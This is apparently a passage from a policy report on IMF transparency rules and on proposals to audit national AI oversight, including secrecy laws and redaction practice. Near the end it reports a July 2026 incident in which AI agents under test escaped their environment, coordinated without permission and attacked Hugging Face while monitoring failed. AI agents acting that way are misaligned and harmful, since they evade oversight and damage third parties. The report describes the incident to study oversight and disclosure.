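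Borrowing governments have less choice about publication, because the IMF's Managing Director will generally not recommend a loan unless the government agrees to publish the staff report on it. In 2023 the IMF published all 81 stand-alone reports on loans and 96 per cent of the 112 stand-alone Article IV reports (Mandel, Naseem and colleagues, 2026, *Key Trends in Implementing the Fund's Transparency Policy*).

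States have been slower to publish assessments of their financial systems than reports on their economies.

| Period | Economic and loan reports published | Financial system assessments published |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2012 | 92% | 73% |
| 2014–2022 | 96% | 86% |
| 2023 | 98% | 90% (9 of 10) |

The figures up to 2022 come from the IMF's *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy* (2024). Tables that the IMF prepared for its 2009 review give rates of 55 to 75 per cent for financial system assessments in earlier years.

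The FSAP also gives governments more influence over the text. Staff may show a government drafts of the detailed assessments of how well it meets international standards. These assessments fall outside the transparency policy, so the IMF publishes them only if the state and IMF management both agree. They carry a general warning that they may contain deletions, so a reader can't tell whether a particular one is complete. The IMF keeps its "safeguards assessments" of central banks' controls confidential.

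### What a state may ask the IMF to remove

A government can ask for deletions on two grounds. One is that a passage is highly market-sensitive, which usually means that it concerns exchange rates, interest rates, banks or the state's ability to pay its debts. The passage must meet three tests:

- The information is not already public.
- It matters to markets in the near term.
- It is specific enough to create a clear risk of a disruptive reaction.

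The other ground is that the passage would reveal a planned policy too early. The information must again be unpublished. It must also consist of operational details, and its release must seriously undermine the government's ability to carry out the plan. The planned date of a devaluation could qualify, because traders would sell the currency beforehand.

Politically sensitive material that fits neither ground has to stay in. For example, ministers could not have a sentence deleted because it might embarrass them by saying that the government had postponed a tax reform until after an election. The IMO's new rules, by contrast, let a state ask for the removal of "sensitive" information and do not define the word.

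Deletions affect only the public version. The Board receives the full text and a memorandum listing the deletions. If the deletions would undermine the overall assessment, the Managing Director must recommend that the IMF not publish the report. The IMF (2003) adopted this safeguard in the same round of changes that confirmed that governments could also seek deletions of material on banking and public finances.

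Governments can also ask the IMF to correct factual errors, ambiguous wording and misstatements of their views. They may not use corrections to change the staff's opinion, but they can publish a reply with the report. If a government disputes a decision on any of these requests, the case can go to IMF management and then to the Board.

Officials can also give staff information in confidence. Staff should normally keep it out of the written report, and if the Board needs it, staff can pass it on orally or through a secure system. Over the few years before the 2024 review, the IMF found only three cases in which staff had mistakenly put confidential information in a country document and the ordinary deletion rules could not remove it. An official can therefore explain a problem privately even though the IMF will publish its conclusions, which protects candour much more directly than keeping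 the whole report secret would.

In 2022 the IMF explained that because its new debt assessments would have a standard format, investors would notice any deletion and take it as bad news. This is close to Prescott's argument that readers think less of banks that stay silent. The IMF therefore chose to remove certain results, such as the near-term risk rating, as a rule instead of case by case. By May 2024 it had published about 150 of these assessments and had found no sign that the deleted results were market-sensitive, though it wanted more experience before drawing a conclusion.

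### Differences between the Board's text and the public text

The IMF's counts of deletions and corrections show how much governments managed to change what its staff wrote. An internal IMF report found substantive changes in more than a third of published reports, according to *IMF Modifies Disclosure Policy to Address Deletions, Delay* (2005). The IMF had often removed parts of its own assessments and recommendations. That count includes both corrections and deletions, so it cannot be compared with the later figures, which cover only deletions.

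| Period | Published country reports with deletions |
|---|---|
| 2009–2012 | About 21% |
| 2014–2022 | About 12% |
| 2022 | 6% |
| 2023 | 15% |

The last two rows exclude compulsory deletions from debt assessments, which would raise the 2023 share to 38 per cent. Corrections are much more common than deletions, and appeared in about three-quarters of reports from 2014 to 2022. But 52 per cent of correction requests from 2018 to 2022 concerned factual errors and 41 per cent concerned ambiguous wording, so most would not necessarily have softened the reports.

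In its 2009 review, the IMF found that most changes to reports followed its rules, but that a minority did not and toned down the message. It still concluded that the rules had helped preserve the candour of the original reports. In 2003, IMF staff had disclosed that reasons other than market sensitivity had played a role in some deletions.

For the 2024 review, IMF staff re-examined about a fifth of the requests from 2019, 2021 and 2022 to delete text or correct ambiguous wording. They thought that the IMF could have decided four corrections (1 per cent of those examined) and two deletions (5 per cent) differently. The check found that the IMF had mostly applied its rules consistently, but it did not test whether the reports were frank to begin with.

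Deletions do not seem to have been more common in reports on rich countries than in reports on poorer ones. Mandel and colleagues write that 13 per cent of reports on emerging and developing economies had deletions in 2023, compared with 2 per cent for advanced economies. These figures appear to be shares of all 207 reports, because rates within each group could not both be lower than the overall rate of 15 per cent. If so, about 15 or 16 per cent of reports on poorer countries had deletions, compared with between 10 and 13 per cent of those on rich ones.

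The fall in deletions after 2012 does not prove that published reports became franker. The share of reports with deletions about the financial sector fell from 12 to 5 per cent, which the IMF attributes partly to the subject becoming less sensitive as the financial crisis receded. Staff could also have learned to leave out passages that governments were likely to challenge. The IMF's count of deletions does not include criticisms that staff drop while drafting.

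The count of requests is also incomplete. About 70 per cent of mission chiefs, the IMF staff who lead the work on a country, forward all or nearly all government requests to be decided on. The others reject some themselves, and the approval rates do not include those rejections. Under the 2026 guidance, staff are to start recording these rejections.

### What officials and staff say about candour

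The IMF surveyed three groups starting at the end of June 2023 and reports the results in a background paper to the *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy*.

| Group | Surveys sent | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Directors | 24 | 21 | 88% |
| National authorities, mainly finance ministries and central banks | 190 | 74 | 39% |
| Mission chiefs | 148 | 109 | 74% |

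The detailed results cover only 19 directors, so one director accounts for about five percentage points.

Seventy-nine per cent of directors, 99 per cent of national authorities and 80 per cent of mission chiefs agreed that the policy protected the candour and independence of staff reports. Answers about actual reports were less reassuring. Forty-eight per cent of the authorities thought that political sensitivities might have made reports less candid or watered down their messages. Among mission chiefs, 48 per cent said that sensitive subjects could limit candour, and 47 per cent said the same of the need to stay on good terms with the government.

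Eighty-three per cent of mission chiefs also said they had felt no pressure from their own managers to weaken a message, and 74 per cent had felt none from directors' offices or national authorities. Two-thirds said that governments respected the rule against negotiating reports. The share was 74 per cent among those who worked on low-income countries, 66 per cent for emerging markets and 55 per cent for advanced economies. Among those who worked on countries with an IMF programme, which usually involves a loan, it was 82 per cent. If these impressions are accurate, rich governments that need no loan may be more inclined to argue over the text.

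The IMF asked directors whether pressure from governments had watered down reports. Seven of the 19 said it had, at least slightly, because a government might otherwise refuse publication. Only two said it had because a government might otherwise cooperate less in future. None of these nine answers was "to a great extent". The sample is tiny, and directors represent the governments concerned, but the answers suggest a weakness in voluntary publication. If an organization wants to publish its reports and needs a state's permission, the state can bargain over their content. Either making publication compulsory or keeping the reports secret would remove that bargaining power.

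Directors and mission chiefs disagreed about whether looser editing rules would help. Ninety per cent of directors wanted more flexibility on corrections and 73 per cent on deletions. Most mission chiefs thought that looser rules would bring more unreasonable requests and less candid reports, a worry that fewer directors shared. Each group has an interest in the answer, because directors would gain influence over the text and mission chiefs would lose a rule they can cite when a minister complains.

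A survey question about the archives comes closer to testing the effect of publicity. The IMF opens Board papers to researchers after three years. Eighty-five per cent of national authorities and 58 per cent of directors thought that opening them earlier would not affect candour, but 42 per cent of directors expected some effect. The respondents were all predicting their own or their colleagues' behaviour.

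The IMF also consulted 22 civil society organizations from 16 countries. The organizations, which had only the public versions to judge by, generally praised the policy, but some thought staff wrote more candidly about some groups of countries than others.

None of these surveys compares candour under publication with candour under secrecy, because nearly all the reports the respondents dealt with were meant to be published. The IMF was also asking about its own policy, and officials who had stopped telling its staff the truth would have had little reason to say so. The IMF promised to keep individual answers confidential, which should have encouraged honest answers, but most national authorities did not reply.

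### States that refuse to publish

States that publish may differ from those that do not, which could bias a comparison of their reports in either direction. If governments block the harshest reports, published reports will look milder than average. But if secretive governments also tell IMF staff less, published reports will look franker, even if publication itself had no effect.

High publication rates limit this problem when the aim is only to describe the reports. Suppose that a share *p* of all reports is public and that readers judge a share *f* of those to be frank. Nobody outside can judge the rest, but the frank share of all reports must lie between

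*pf* and *pf* + (1 − *p*).

Suppose *f* is 80 per cent. With 96 per cent of reports published, as for the IMF's economic and loan reports, the true share lies between about 77 and 81 per cent. With 86 per cent published, as for financial system assessments, it lies between 69 and 83 per cent. With 55 per cent published, the lowest of the earlier rates for those assessments, it could be from 44 to 89 per cent, which is too wide a range to infer much about all the reports from the published ones.

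High publication rates, however, make it harder to find out how publication affects candour, because few unpublished papers remain for comparison. From 2014 to 2022, states withheld 65 of more than 1,600 country papers, and 11 countries accounted for 41 of those. A study of published and unpublished papers would largely be comparing those 11 governments with everyone else.

For about 78 per cent of the unpublished papers, the government had either asked for no changes or received every change it asked for, so disputes over particular sentences don't explain most refusals. Removing a few lines does little for a government that dislikes the main conclusion. The IMF suggests that general concerns about the report or political sensitivities may have played a part.

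Loan reports do not solve the selection problem, even though almost all of them are public. Countries that borrow from the IMF are usually in economic trouble, and needing money gives a government reasons to disclose some problems and hide others.

A stronger study would follow the same country before and after it began to publish its reports. Independent readers could score the versions sent to the Board without knowing which ones staff had expected to be published. They could also check whether the reports had identified weaknesses that later caused a crisis, because a bluntly worded report can still miss the main problem. The study would still have to allow for other changes, such as a new government or better economic data.

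### From economic advice to safety audits

The IMF's experience is good evidence that an international organization can publish criticism of almost all its members year after year without losing their cooperation. It also suggests that narrow editing rules can keep most of a critical text intact. It is weaker evidence about what officials would tell a safety auditor.

Safety auditors depend more than IMF economists on the officials they meet. An economist can check a finance minister's account against trade figures, bond prices and forecasts made by others, but an auditor who wants to know whether inspectors really visited an aircraft hangar has few sources outside the authority. The auditor would therefore lose more if officials became guarded. Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) teams are in a similar position to safety auditors, because much of what they need to know about bank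 supervision is in confidential files. Evidence from the FSAP would thus apply to safety audits better than evidence from economic reports, but the surveys do not report separate results on the candour of FSAP assessments.

The IMF's private channel would also be harder to use in an audit. An economist can take a confidential detail into account and publish only a general judgement. But if a safety official admits that nobody has inspected an airline for two years, that fact is the audit finding, and a report that left it out would be misleading. The auditor could still keep the official's name confidential.

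Publication is usually less dangerous in safety than in finance. A published warning that a bank may fail can make depositors withdraw their money and so cause the failure. Few safety findings outside security carry such a risk. For security weaknesses, a safety organization could use the IMF's tests with little rewording: whether the information is already public, whether it is specific, and whether it could do harm soon. If it copied the IMF's deletion rules for everything else, it would probably allow more deletions than it needed.

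Unlike the IMF, ICAO and the IMO have no loans to withhold from a government that refuses publication. Their auditors also see a given administration only once every several years, so officials have less chance to learn from experience that frankness does them no harm. However, the auditors work from binding requirements and written evidence, which leave less room to bargain over tone than forecasts or judgements about economic policy do.

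## Proposals to audit national AI oversight, and what such an audit would uncover

Aviation, shipping and nuclear power each have an international body that examines national regulators, but artificial intelligence has none. As of October 2026, no international organization appears to have audited a state's AI authority, although since 2023 researchers have proposed audits modelled on those of ICAO and the IMO.

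Most of what people call "AI auditing" concerns companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, covers outside assessments of safety and security practices at leading developers. Such audits check whether a company tested its model properly and protects it from theft. An audit of national AI oversight would examine whether the national authority found out when a company failed to do so, and how it responded.

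### AI authorities and their duties in late 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Developers whose models pose a systemic risk must test them, document the results and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least*.

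In the United States, the main binding rules come from individual states. Illinois law requires annual outside audits of AI developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and developers must register from November 2026. At the national level, six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that provides for internal controls and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Both sets of auditors examine companies, so a separate audit would have to establish whether any public authority reads and acts on the auditors' reports.

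Several governments also have AI safety or security institutes, which test models. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relies on voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes a meeting in Seoul where the institutes' international network worked on best practice. It covers how to test AI systems, not how well governments supervise the companies that build them.

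The United States may create a new AI regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* lists open questions, including who would pay for it and whether it would have guaranteed access to models or need each developer's permission. An auditor of AI oversight would ask any AI authority both questions.

Some studies already compare how countries govern AI. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes baseline diagnostics and draft action plans under UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, but this work is still at an early stage. Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* draws on more than 50 interviews with regulators, companies and others in Australia, Brussels, Canada, France, Singapore and the United Kingdom. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries using public searches. On its scale for AI agents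 (systems that carry out tasks on their own), a country reaches Tier B if it has policy arrangements specific to agents. Only the two higher tiers require evidence that a regulator has taken action.

None of these studies is an audit, because nobody inspected an authority's files and demanded proof. A researcher working from public documents can learn that a state requires incident reports, but not that the reports have gone unread for six months.

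### The 2023 plan to certify states

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify jurisdictions instead of firms. They modelled it on ICAO, the IMO and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and evaluates how states apply them. A month earlier, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had pointed to the same three bodies because they monitor jurisdictions and in some cases check enforcement.

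The IAIO would examine whether a state had put the international standards into law and whether it could reliably enforce them. As one possible standard, Trager and colleagues suggested that every state should license three activities:

- Developing and deploying models trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations.
- Running a firm that trains such models, which would have to show that its systems were secure.
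- Operating a data centre above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips. The operator would have to turn away unlicensed developers.

A state without a certificate would lose trade. Certified states would ban imports of any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified state, and could refuse to sell that state advanced chips. In a stronger version of the plan, a state would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. Governments usually struggle to agree on punishing a state that breaks an agreement, but these penalties would apply unless governments acted to stop them.

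This is a much heavier penalty than a poor ICAO score, and it would make officials less candid. In the earlier illustration, an official disclosed a weakness only if the auditors had more than about a 44 per cent chance of finding it anyway. If the harm from exposure rises from 6 to 20, because the country would lose chips and markets, that threshold rises to about 78 per cent. Keeping the reports confidential would not solve the problem, since most of the harm comes from losing the certificate.

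A certificate also needs a pass mark. Trager and colleagues wrote of certifying states that "achieve and maintain full compliance", but almost no state would meet that standard in aviation. Oman came fifth in the world with 95.95 per cent, so at most four states could have had a perfect score. The IAIO would need either a lower pass mark, which would hide large differences between certified states, or a short list of requirements that every certified state must meet.

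Trager and colleagues noted that ICAO publishes each state's level of compliance, but they did not set out such a rule for the IAIO. The list of certified states could hardly stay secret, because importers and customs officers would need it. Trager and colleagues did not specify whether anyone outside the audited state would learn why it was refused certification.

The plan would also let the IAIO monitor firms directly for states that cannot afford their own technical authority. The IAIO would then be certifying a system of oversight that it partly ran itself. ICAO has a version of this conflict because it helps states fix the faults its auditors find, but it does not inspect airlines for them. An AI body would need separate teams for monitoring firms and auditing states, and probably an outside check on its own monitoring.

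Trager and colleagues cited a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers, as evidence that such regimes work. ICAO did not begin assessing regulators until 1995, so audits cannot explain most of that fall. They also reported that 76 per cent of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. This evidence is more relevant, although they conceded that FATF's effect on money laundering itself is hard to assess.

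### Proposals of 2025 and 2026

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, based his proposal on the IAEA's nuclear safeguards rather than on ICAO. His International AI Agency would monitor firms and large computing clusters, and might eventually inspect data centres. It would also harmonize national regimes, and a state without a regime certified by the agency could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks his agency differs from the IAIO in degree rather than in kind.

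Threatening to cut off a state's supply of chips would put strong pressure on it, because chips go out of date within a few years and the state cannot stockpile them. But the supply chain is concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The threat would therefore affect importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia most, and would hardly affect the United States, which has many of the developers. ICAO's audits at least apply to powerful and weak states on the same terms.

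Two proposals from July 2026 deal more with who should make the rules than with auditing national oversight. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) responds to AI executives who had asked the G7 governments for a common standards body. It argues that governments and civil society should help set the standards, and that noncompliance should have consequences similar to blacklisting by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The audits it mentions are of companies' conduct.

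In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang starts from China's 2025 proposal for an AI organization and argues for one based on a treaty, with powers to monitor compliance. Huang praises the rule that states must notify ICAO when they depart from its standards, and credits it with a culture of compliance sustained by "peer visibility". But states can only report the departures they know about, and ICAO's auditors found that even some rich countries had no systematic way of finding their own.

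| Proposal | Who would examine whom | Standard | Consequence of failing | Publication of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | IAIO certifies states | Minimum rules and the capacity to enforce them | Loss of trade in AI products, and possibly in chips | No rule for the IAIO's reports |
| Belfield | An agency monitors firms and data centres, and certifies national regimes | Safeguards that grow out of the AI institutes' work | No advanced chips | Expects institutes to share model test results, perhaps publicly with redactions |
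| Brookings | Auditors review companies | Rules on market behaviour that governments, companies and civil society agree | Enforcement comparable to FATF's | No rule |
| Völkerrechtsblog | A treaty body monitors states | Binding minimum standards for civilian AI | Treaty enforcement and dispute resolution | No rule for audits |

Belfield's remark about redactions concerns tests of models, so none of the four proposals has a rule on who may read an audit of a national authority. That is a serious gap, since the members of ICAO and the IMO argued for years about who may read such audits.

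Other proposals would need less formal structure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses FATF-style peer review for the oversight of large computing facilities. Governments would check one another against common standards without a formal treaty. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes relying on private certifiers, which international accreditation networks would recognize across borders.

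Private certification reduces the work of a national authority, but someone still has to supervise the certifiers. Shipping has long relied on private surveyors, and the IMO's auditors found that 14 of the first 18 states they audited did not supervise them properly. If a state lets private firms certify AI systems, an oversight audit should probably begin with how the state supervises those firms.

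### ICAO's eight elements applied to an AI authority

ICAO's critical elements transfer to AI with few changes. All the findings below are invented.

| Element | Possible finding about an AI authority | What publication would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | The authority can fine developers but cannot enter their data centres | Nothing secret, since anyone can read the law |
| 2. Regulations | Developers must report "serious incidents", but no rule defines one | Nothing secret |
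| 3. System and functions | The authority's minister also promotes the AI industry, and its budget depends on a levy that developers can contest each year | Nothing secret, though it would embarrass the government |
| 4. Qualified staff | One employee can judge a developer's tests for help with biological weapons | Mainly a shortage of staff, but also a danger that the authority can barely check |
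| 5. Guidance, tools and information | The authority keeps its secret test questions on an ordinary office network | Where to steal the tests |
| 6. Licensing and approval | The authority approved a named model before it received the results of a required test | Which model may have an unexamined dangerous capability |
| 7. Surveillance | Inspectors have never checked who can copy the weights at a named company | Where a thief might find the weights poorly guarded |
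| 8. Resolution of problems | A known way round a model's safeguards still works five months after the authority heard of it | That the method works, and possibly how |

Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's controls. A thief would copy the weights and leave the original in place, so the authority might not find out. Secret test questions also need protection, because a developer that saw them could train its model to pass.

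Findings under the first three elements concern ordinary institutional weakness, and much of the evidence is already public. An auditor would find that the White House accord is not a law and gives no official the right to inspect anything. Voluntary testing agreements raise the same doubt about surveillance, because an institute that needs a developer's consent to examine its models may lose access when the developer objects. Japan's nuclear inspectors sometimes relied on a similar "gentlemen's agreement".

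Independence would probably be the most contentious institutional question. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that aviation separates airlines, regulators and accident investigators, and warns that without this separation companies may suppress incident reports or regulators may politicize them. An auditor could therefore check whether anyone outside the AI authority investigates serious incidents. An authority that investigates a model it approved has a reason to blame the developer or bad luck. The auditor would also have to check whether the authority is independent in practice as well as in law, since in 2007 the IAEA's reviewers accepted that Japan's regulator was "effectively independent" even though it sat inside a ministry that promoted nuclear power.

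Audits are likely to find staffing problems often, because the expertise needed to write standards sits largely in a small number of private organizations, as Trager and colleagues note. An authority that borrows staff from a developer gains expertise but loses some independence from that company. The auditor could check how many employees can run a dangerous-capability test themselves, how many came from companies they now supervise, and what happens to a disputed result when the only specialist leaves. Few of these facts would help an attacker if they were published.

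Elements 5 to 8 are harder to classify because each can produce both kinds of finding. The lack of an inspection schedule is an institutional fault, as is a missing manual for handling incident reports. The danger lies in publishing details such as the company, the test or the method of attack. Element 6 may not apply in a state that does not license models. ICAO's practice of counting only applicable questions would then leave it out of the score, which would be too high for a state that ought to license them.

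The auditors would still have to see some of the details. To judge surveillance, they need to pick several inspections and check the files to see what the inspectors examined and whether they understood it. To judge the resolution of problems, they need to trace known faults through to the fix. Those files could describe a developer's security or a model's most dangerous abilities, even if the final report mentioned neither. An audit that avoided all secret material could cover laws, budgets and staff numbers well, but it would miss surveillance and the resolution of problems, which are among the weakest parts of aviation oversight.

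### Objections to the aviation model, and the replies

Few countries have a frontier developer. Belfield thinks international governance can focus on five to ten of the biggest companies, whereas nearly every state has an airline, an airport or foreign aircraft overhead. A worldwide audit programme might therefore spend most of its money on authorities with little to supervise.

One reply is to fit the audit to the country. The IMO audited some states only on general and flag state duties because of their location, and an AI body could likewise leave out model development in countries that do none. Auditors would still have something to examine in many more states than those that develop advanced models, because running such a model takes far less computing power than creating one. ICT4Peace (2026) would limit binding rules to extreme risks, such as loss of control over the most capable systems,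 and leave most other matters to national governments. It adds that broad support for such rules depends on giving other states access to AI as part of the same bargain.

These replies deal with the wasted effort, but having so few developer states causes other problems. A world average means little if only three or four authorities supervise the most capable models. Auditors would also be scarce. ICAO borrows experts from its members, but most people who could judge an authority's tests of a frontier model work for a developer or for one of the few governments with a strong AI institute. The audited state might reasonably object to auditors from either group.

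Rivalry between states makes this worse. All 193 UN member states joined a dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, but Brookings titled one piece *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Trager and colleagues warned that governments might use a monitoring body to learn what rival states' firms can do, as some are believed to have done through the IAEA. Belfield thought an agency made up of American allies was more likely than one that also included China.

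Trager and colleagues reply that auditing states is safer than auditing firms, because the national authority would deal with its own developers and act as a "firewall" between their secrets and the international body. This is a good answer for laws, budgets and staffing, but a weaker one for inspections and repairs, because the auditors need to see the authority's files. Trager and colleagues accept that leading states would probably refuse to share some information even when sharing it would serve the public.

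A group of friendly governments could start without the others, since they would trust one another with more information. But the audits would leave out the state whose oversight the members most wanted to know about. China might also organize its own audits, and each group could end up certifying its friends.

A more basic objection is that there is no agreed standard. ICAO's auditors rely on binding requirements, but no worldwide treaty creates any for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized OpenAI's plan for governing frontier AI for leaving measurement methods, thresholds and the bodies that would assess companies largely undeveloped. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) concluded that no existing institution could be "copy-pasted", and that a UN body should build consensus rather than act as a technical regulator.

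Auditors could begin by checking whether each authority does what its national law requires. If a statute requires yearly inspections, they can check whether inspectors carried them out, even if governments disagree about what makes a model dangerous. Voluntary reviews like the IAEA's would also avoid the need for a treaty. But if a state's law required nothing of its authority, auditors would have no failures to record. A short list of requirements common to all states would prevent this. It could include a legal right to inspect, protected funding, a duty to receive incident reports and a way to make developers fix faults.

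*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) raises a technical version of the objection. Engineers certify aircraft systems by tracing them back to written requirements, and AI systems do not derive from requirements in that way. This is an obstacle to certifying a model like an aircraft part. It matters less for an audit of the authority, because auditors can check its laws, manuals and inspection records as they would an aviation regulator's.

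AI also changes faster than aircraft do. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls the audit of a model before release "a moving target" and says people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about airworthiness, but it still treats aviation as a useful example. ITU reports that a technical standard often takes 18 to 36 months to write. Thresholds also become outdated quickly. The 2023 plan used 10<sup>24</sup> operations as its example, and in September 2024 Belfield described 10<sup>26</sup> as the emerging standard.

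The pace of change in AI is a stronger argument against detailed rules about models than against audits of the authorities that oversee them. Officials' ability to enter a data centre, and their risk of losing their budget when they annoy a minister, do not depend on the latest model. Auditors could also check how the authority keeps its rules current. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* suggests that governance documents should state the limits within which they remain valid, so that exceeding those limits triggers a review. For example, a rule with a computation threshold could require a review whenever a model below the threshold shows a capability the rule was meant to cover.

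Audits would have to be much more frequent than in shipping. Belfield expected a new generation of frontier models every one to two years, so an authority audited on the IMO's nine-year cycle could face four to nine generations between audits. Continuous monitoring would help, but a state's own updates are least reliable about whether its inspections work. Scarce auditors would be better used on short visits after a major incident or a new generation of models than on full audits of every state at a fixed interval.

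## Deciding who may see each finding of an AI oversight audit

A single page of an AI oversight audit could contain both findings that would be dangerous to publish and findings that are only embarrassing, so someone has to decide separately whether to release each one. Existing secrecy rules for AI mostly cover documents about developers, but they would also affect what auditors could read and quote.

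### Secrecy rules for AI in 2026

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models: large developers)* (2025), a developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The clause does not require anyone outside the company to check that a redaction was justified.

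New York's RAISE Act had a stronger check when the governor first signed it in December 2025. It required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and to publish a redacted summary of a yearly outside audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 27 March 2026. The replacement's redaction clause, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is almost identical to California's.

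Both laws also keep the reports that developers send to the authorities about critical safety incidents out of public view.

| Critical safety incidents | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's usual deadline for reporting one | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Authority's deadline for reviewing the report | None | None |
| Access through public records requests | No | No |
| Who else may receive the report | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other governmental entities |
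| Yearly digest without names | From 2027 | From 2028 |

An international audit body is not on California's list of recipients, and it is unclear whether it would count as a "governmental entity" in New York. A country with similar laws would probably have to change them before its AI authority could share such files with foreign auditors. The digests may also be less anonymous than they look. If only a few companies train the most advanced models, and newspapers have covered one serious incident that year, readers can guess which company was involved.

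In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act imposes a duty of confidentiality. The European Commission's *Recital 167* says that authorities should protect trade secrets, public and national security, and the effective implementation of the Act. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) objected that these rules favour companies. Regulators must show that disclosure is "strictly necessary", a test the Act does not define, while a company can often block access by claiming a trade secret. An authority could make the same claim to block its own auditors. Under ICAO's rule on evidence, a state fails an audit question if it cannot prove compliance, which would discourage such claims.

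Government institutes that test models also withhold details. In May 2024 the British institute published results for five models that it identified only by colour. Readers could learn how capable the models were, but not which company's model had done badly.

### What the Hugging Face reports made public

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page account of the incident. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had asked for. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the public learned when the attack took place, that OpenAI did not know about it until a week later, and that the company's monitoring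 had failed to alert its researchers. The outside investigators added that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

These are the sort of facts an oversight audit would need to publish, and they do not explain how to repeat the attack. OpenAI's report contained no computer code and left out the exact instructions the company had given the agents. Hugging Face's July report did include code, along with evidence from its systems. The risk of helping another attacker does not easily explain this difference on its own, since Hugging Face had at least as much reason as OpenAI to avoid it.

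Under the terms described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the investigators' private report had used more than 100. In return, METR put a "redaction summary statement" on the first page, saying that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted it. Readers without access to the private report can therefore still learn whether the omissions mattered.

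METR also admitted that its staff drafted, edited and redacted their report knowing it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced their decisions. Auditors of governments rarely acknowledge such pressure. METR's staff stood by their conclusions. OpenAI had also excluded its own investigation and planned remedies from METR's review. An oversight auditor would have to examine both, along with what the public authorities did when they heard of the break-in.

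### Deadlines for repair

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, but at first withholds its criticisms of a firm's quality controls, the routines meant to prevent such faults. According to PCAOB's *Remediation*, section 104(g)(2) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act keeps those criticisms secret if the firm addresses them to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. Otherwise, the Board makes them public.

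The firm can first ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the Board, to review the decision. Under the PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, the test is whether the firm made "sufficient effort and progress" during the year, so a firm can keep a criticism secret without fully fixing the fault. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Publishes Extra Guidance on Remediation Process* (2024) reports that in October 2024 the PCAOB issued extra guidance on how to use the 12 months and on why some criticisms persist. This suggests that the deadline does not always produce a lasting repair.

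The rule's effect is hard to measure from outside because the public sees only the criticisms that firms failed to address. If the Board publishes fewer criticisms, firms may be fixing more problems, or the Board may have become easier to satisfy. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) raised the same doubt about the recent improvement in the largest firms' inspection results. The improvement could reflect better auditing or pressure on the PCAOB from a deregulatory SEC, and because the PCAOB's internal processes are not public, any answer "must be speculative". Yearly totals of criticisms made, closed and published would help, as would a count of closed criticisms that inspectors had to raise again.

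A rule of this kind depends on somebody checking the repair. In the earlier illustration, a real repair had a net cost of 2 to the authority, and publicity cost 6. Suppose that a cosmetic repair, such as a manual nobody follows, costs 1 and that the auditors see through it with probability *d*. The real repair is then the cheaper choice if

1 + 6*d* > 2,

which means that the auditors need to catch only a little more than one cosmetic repair in six. If publicity costs just 2, they need to catch more than half. A deadline therefore works best where publication would hurt, and worst for a government whose voters and trading partners pay no attention.

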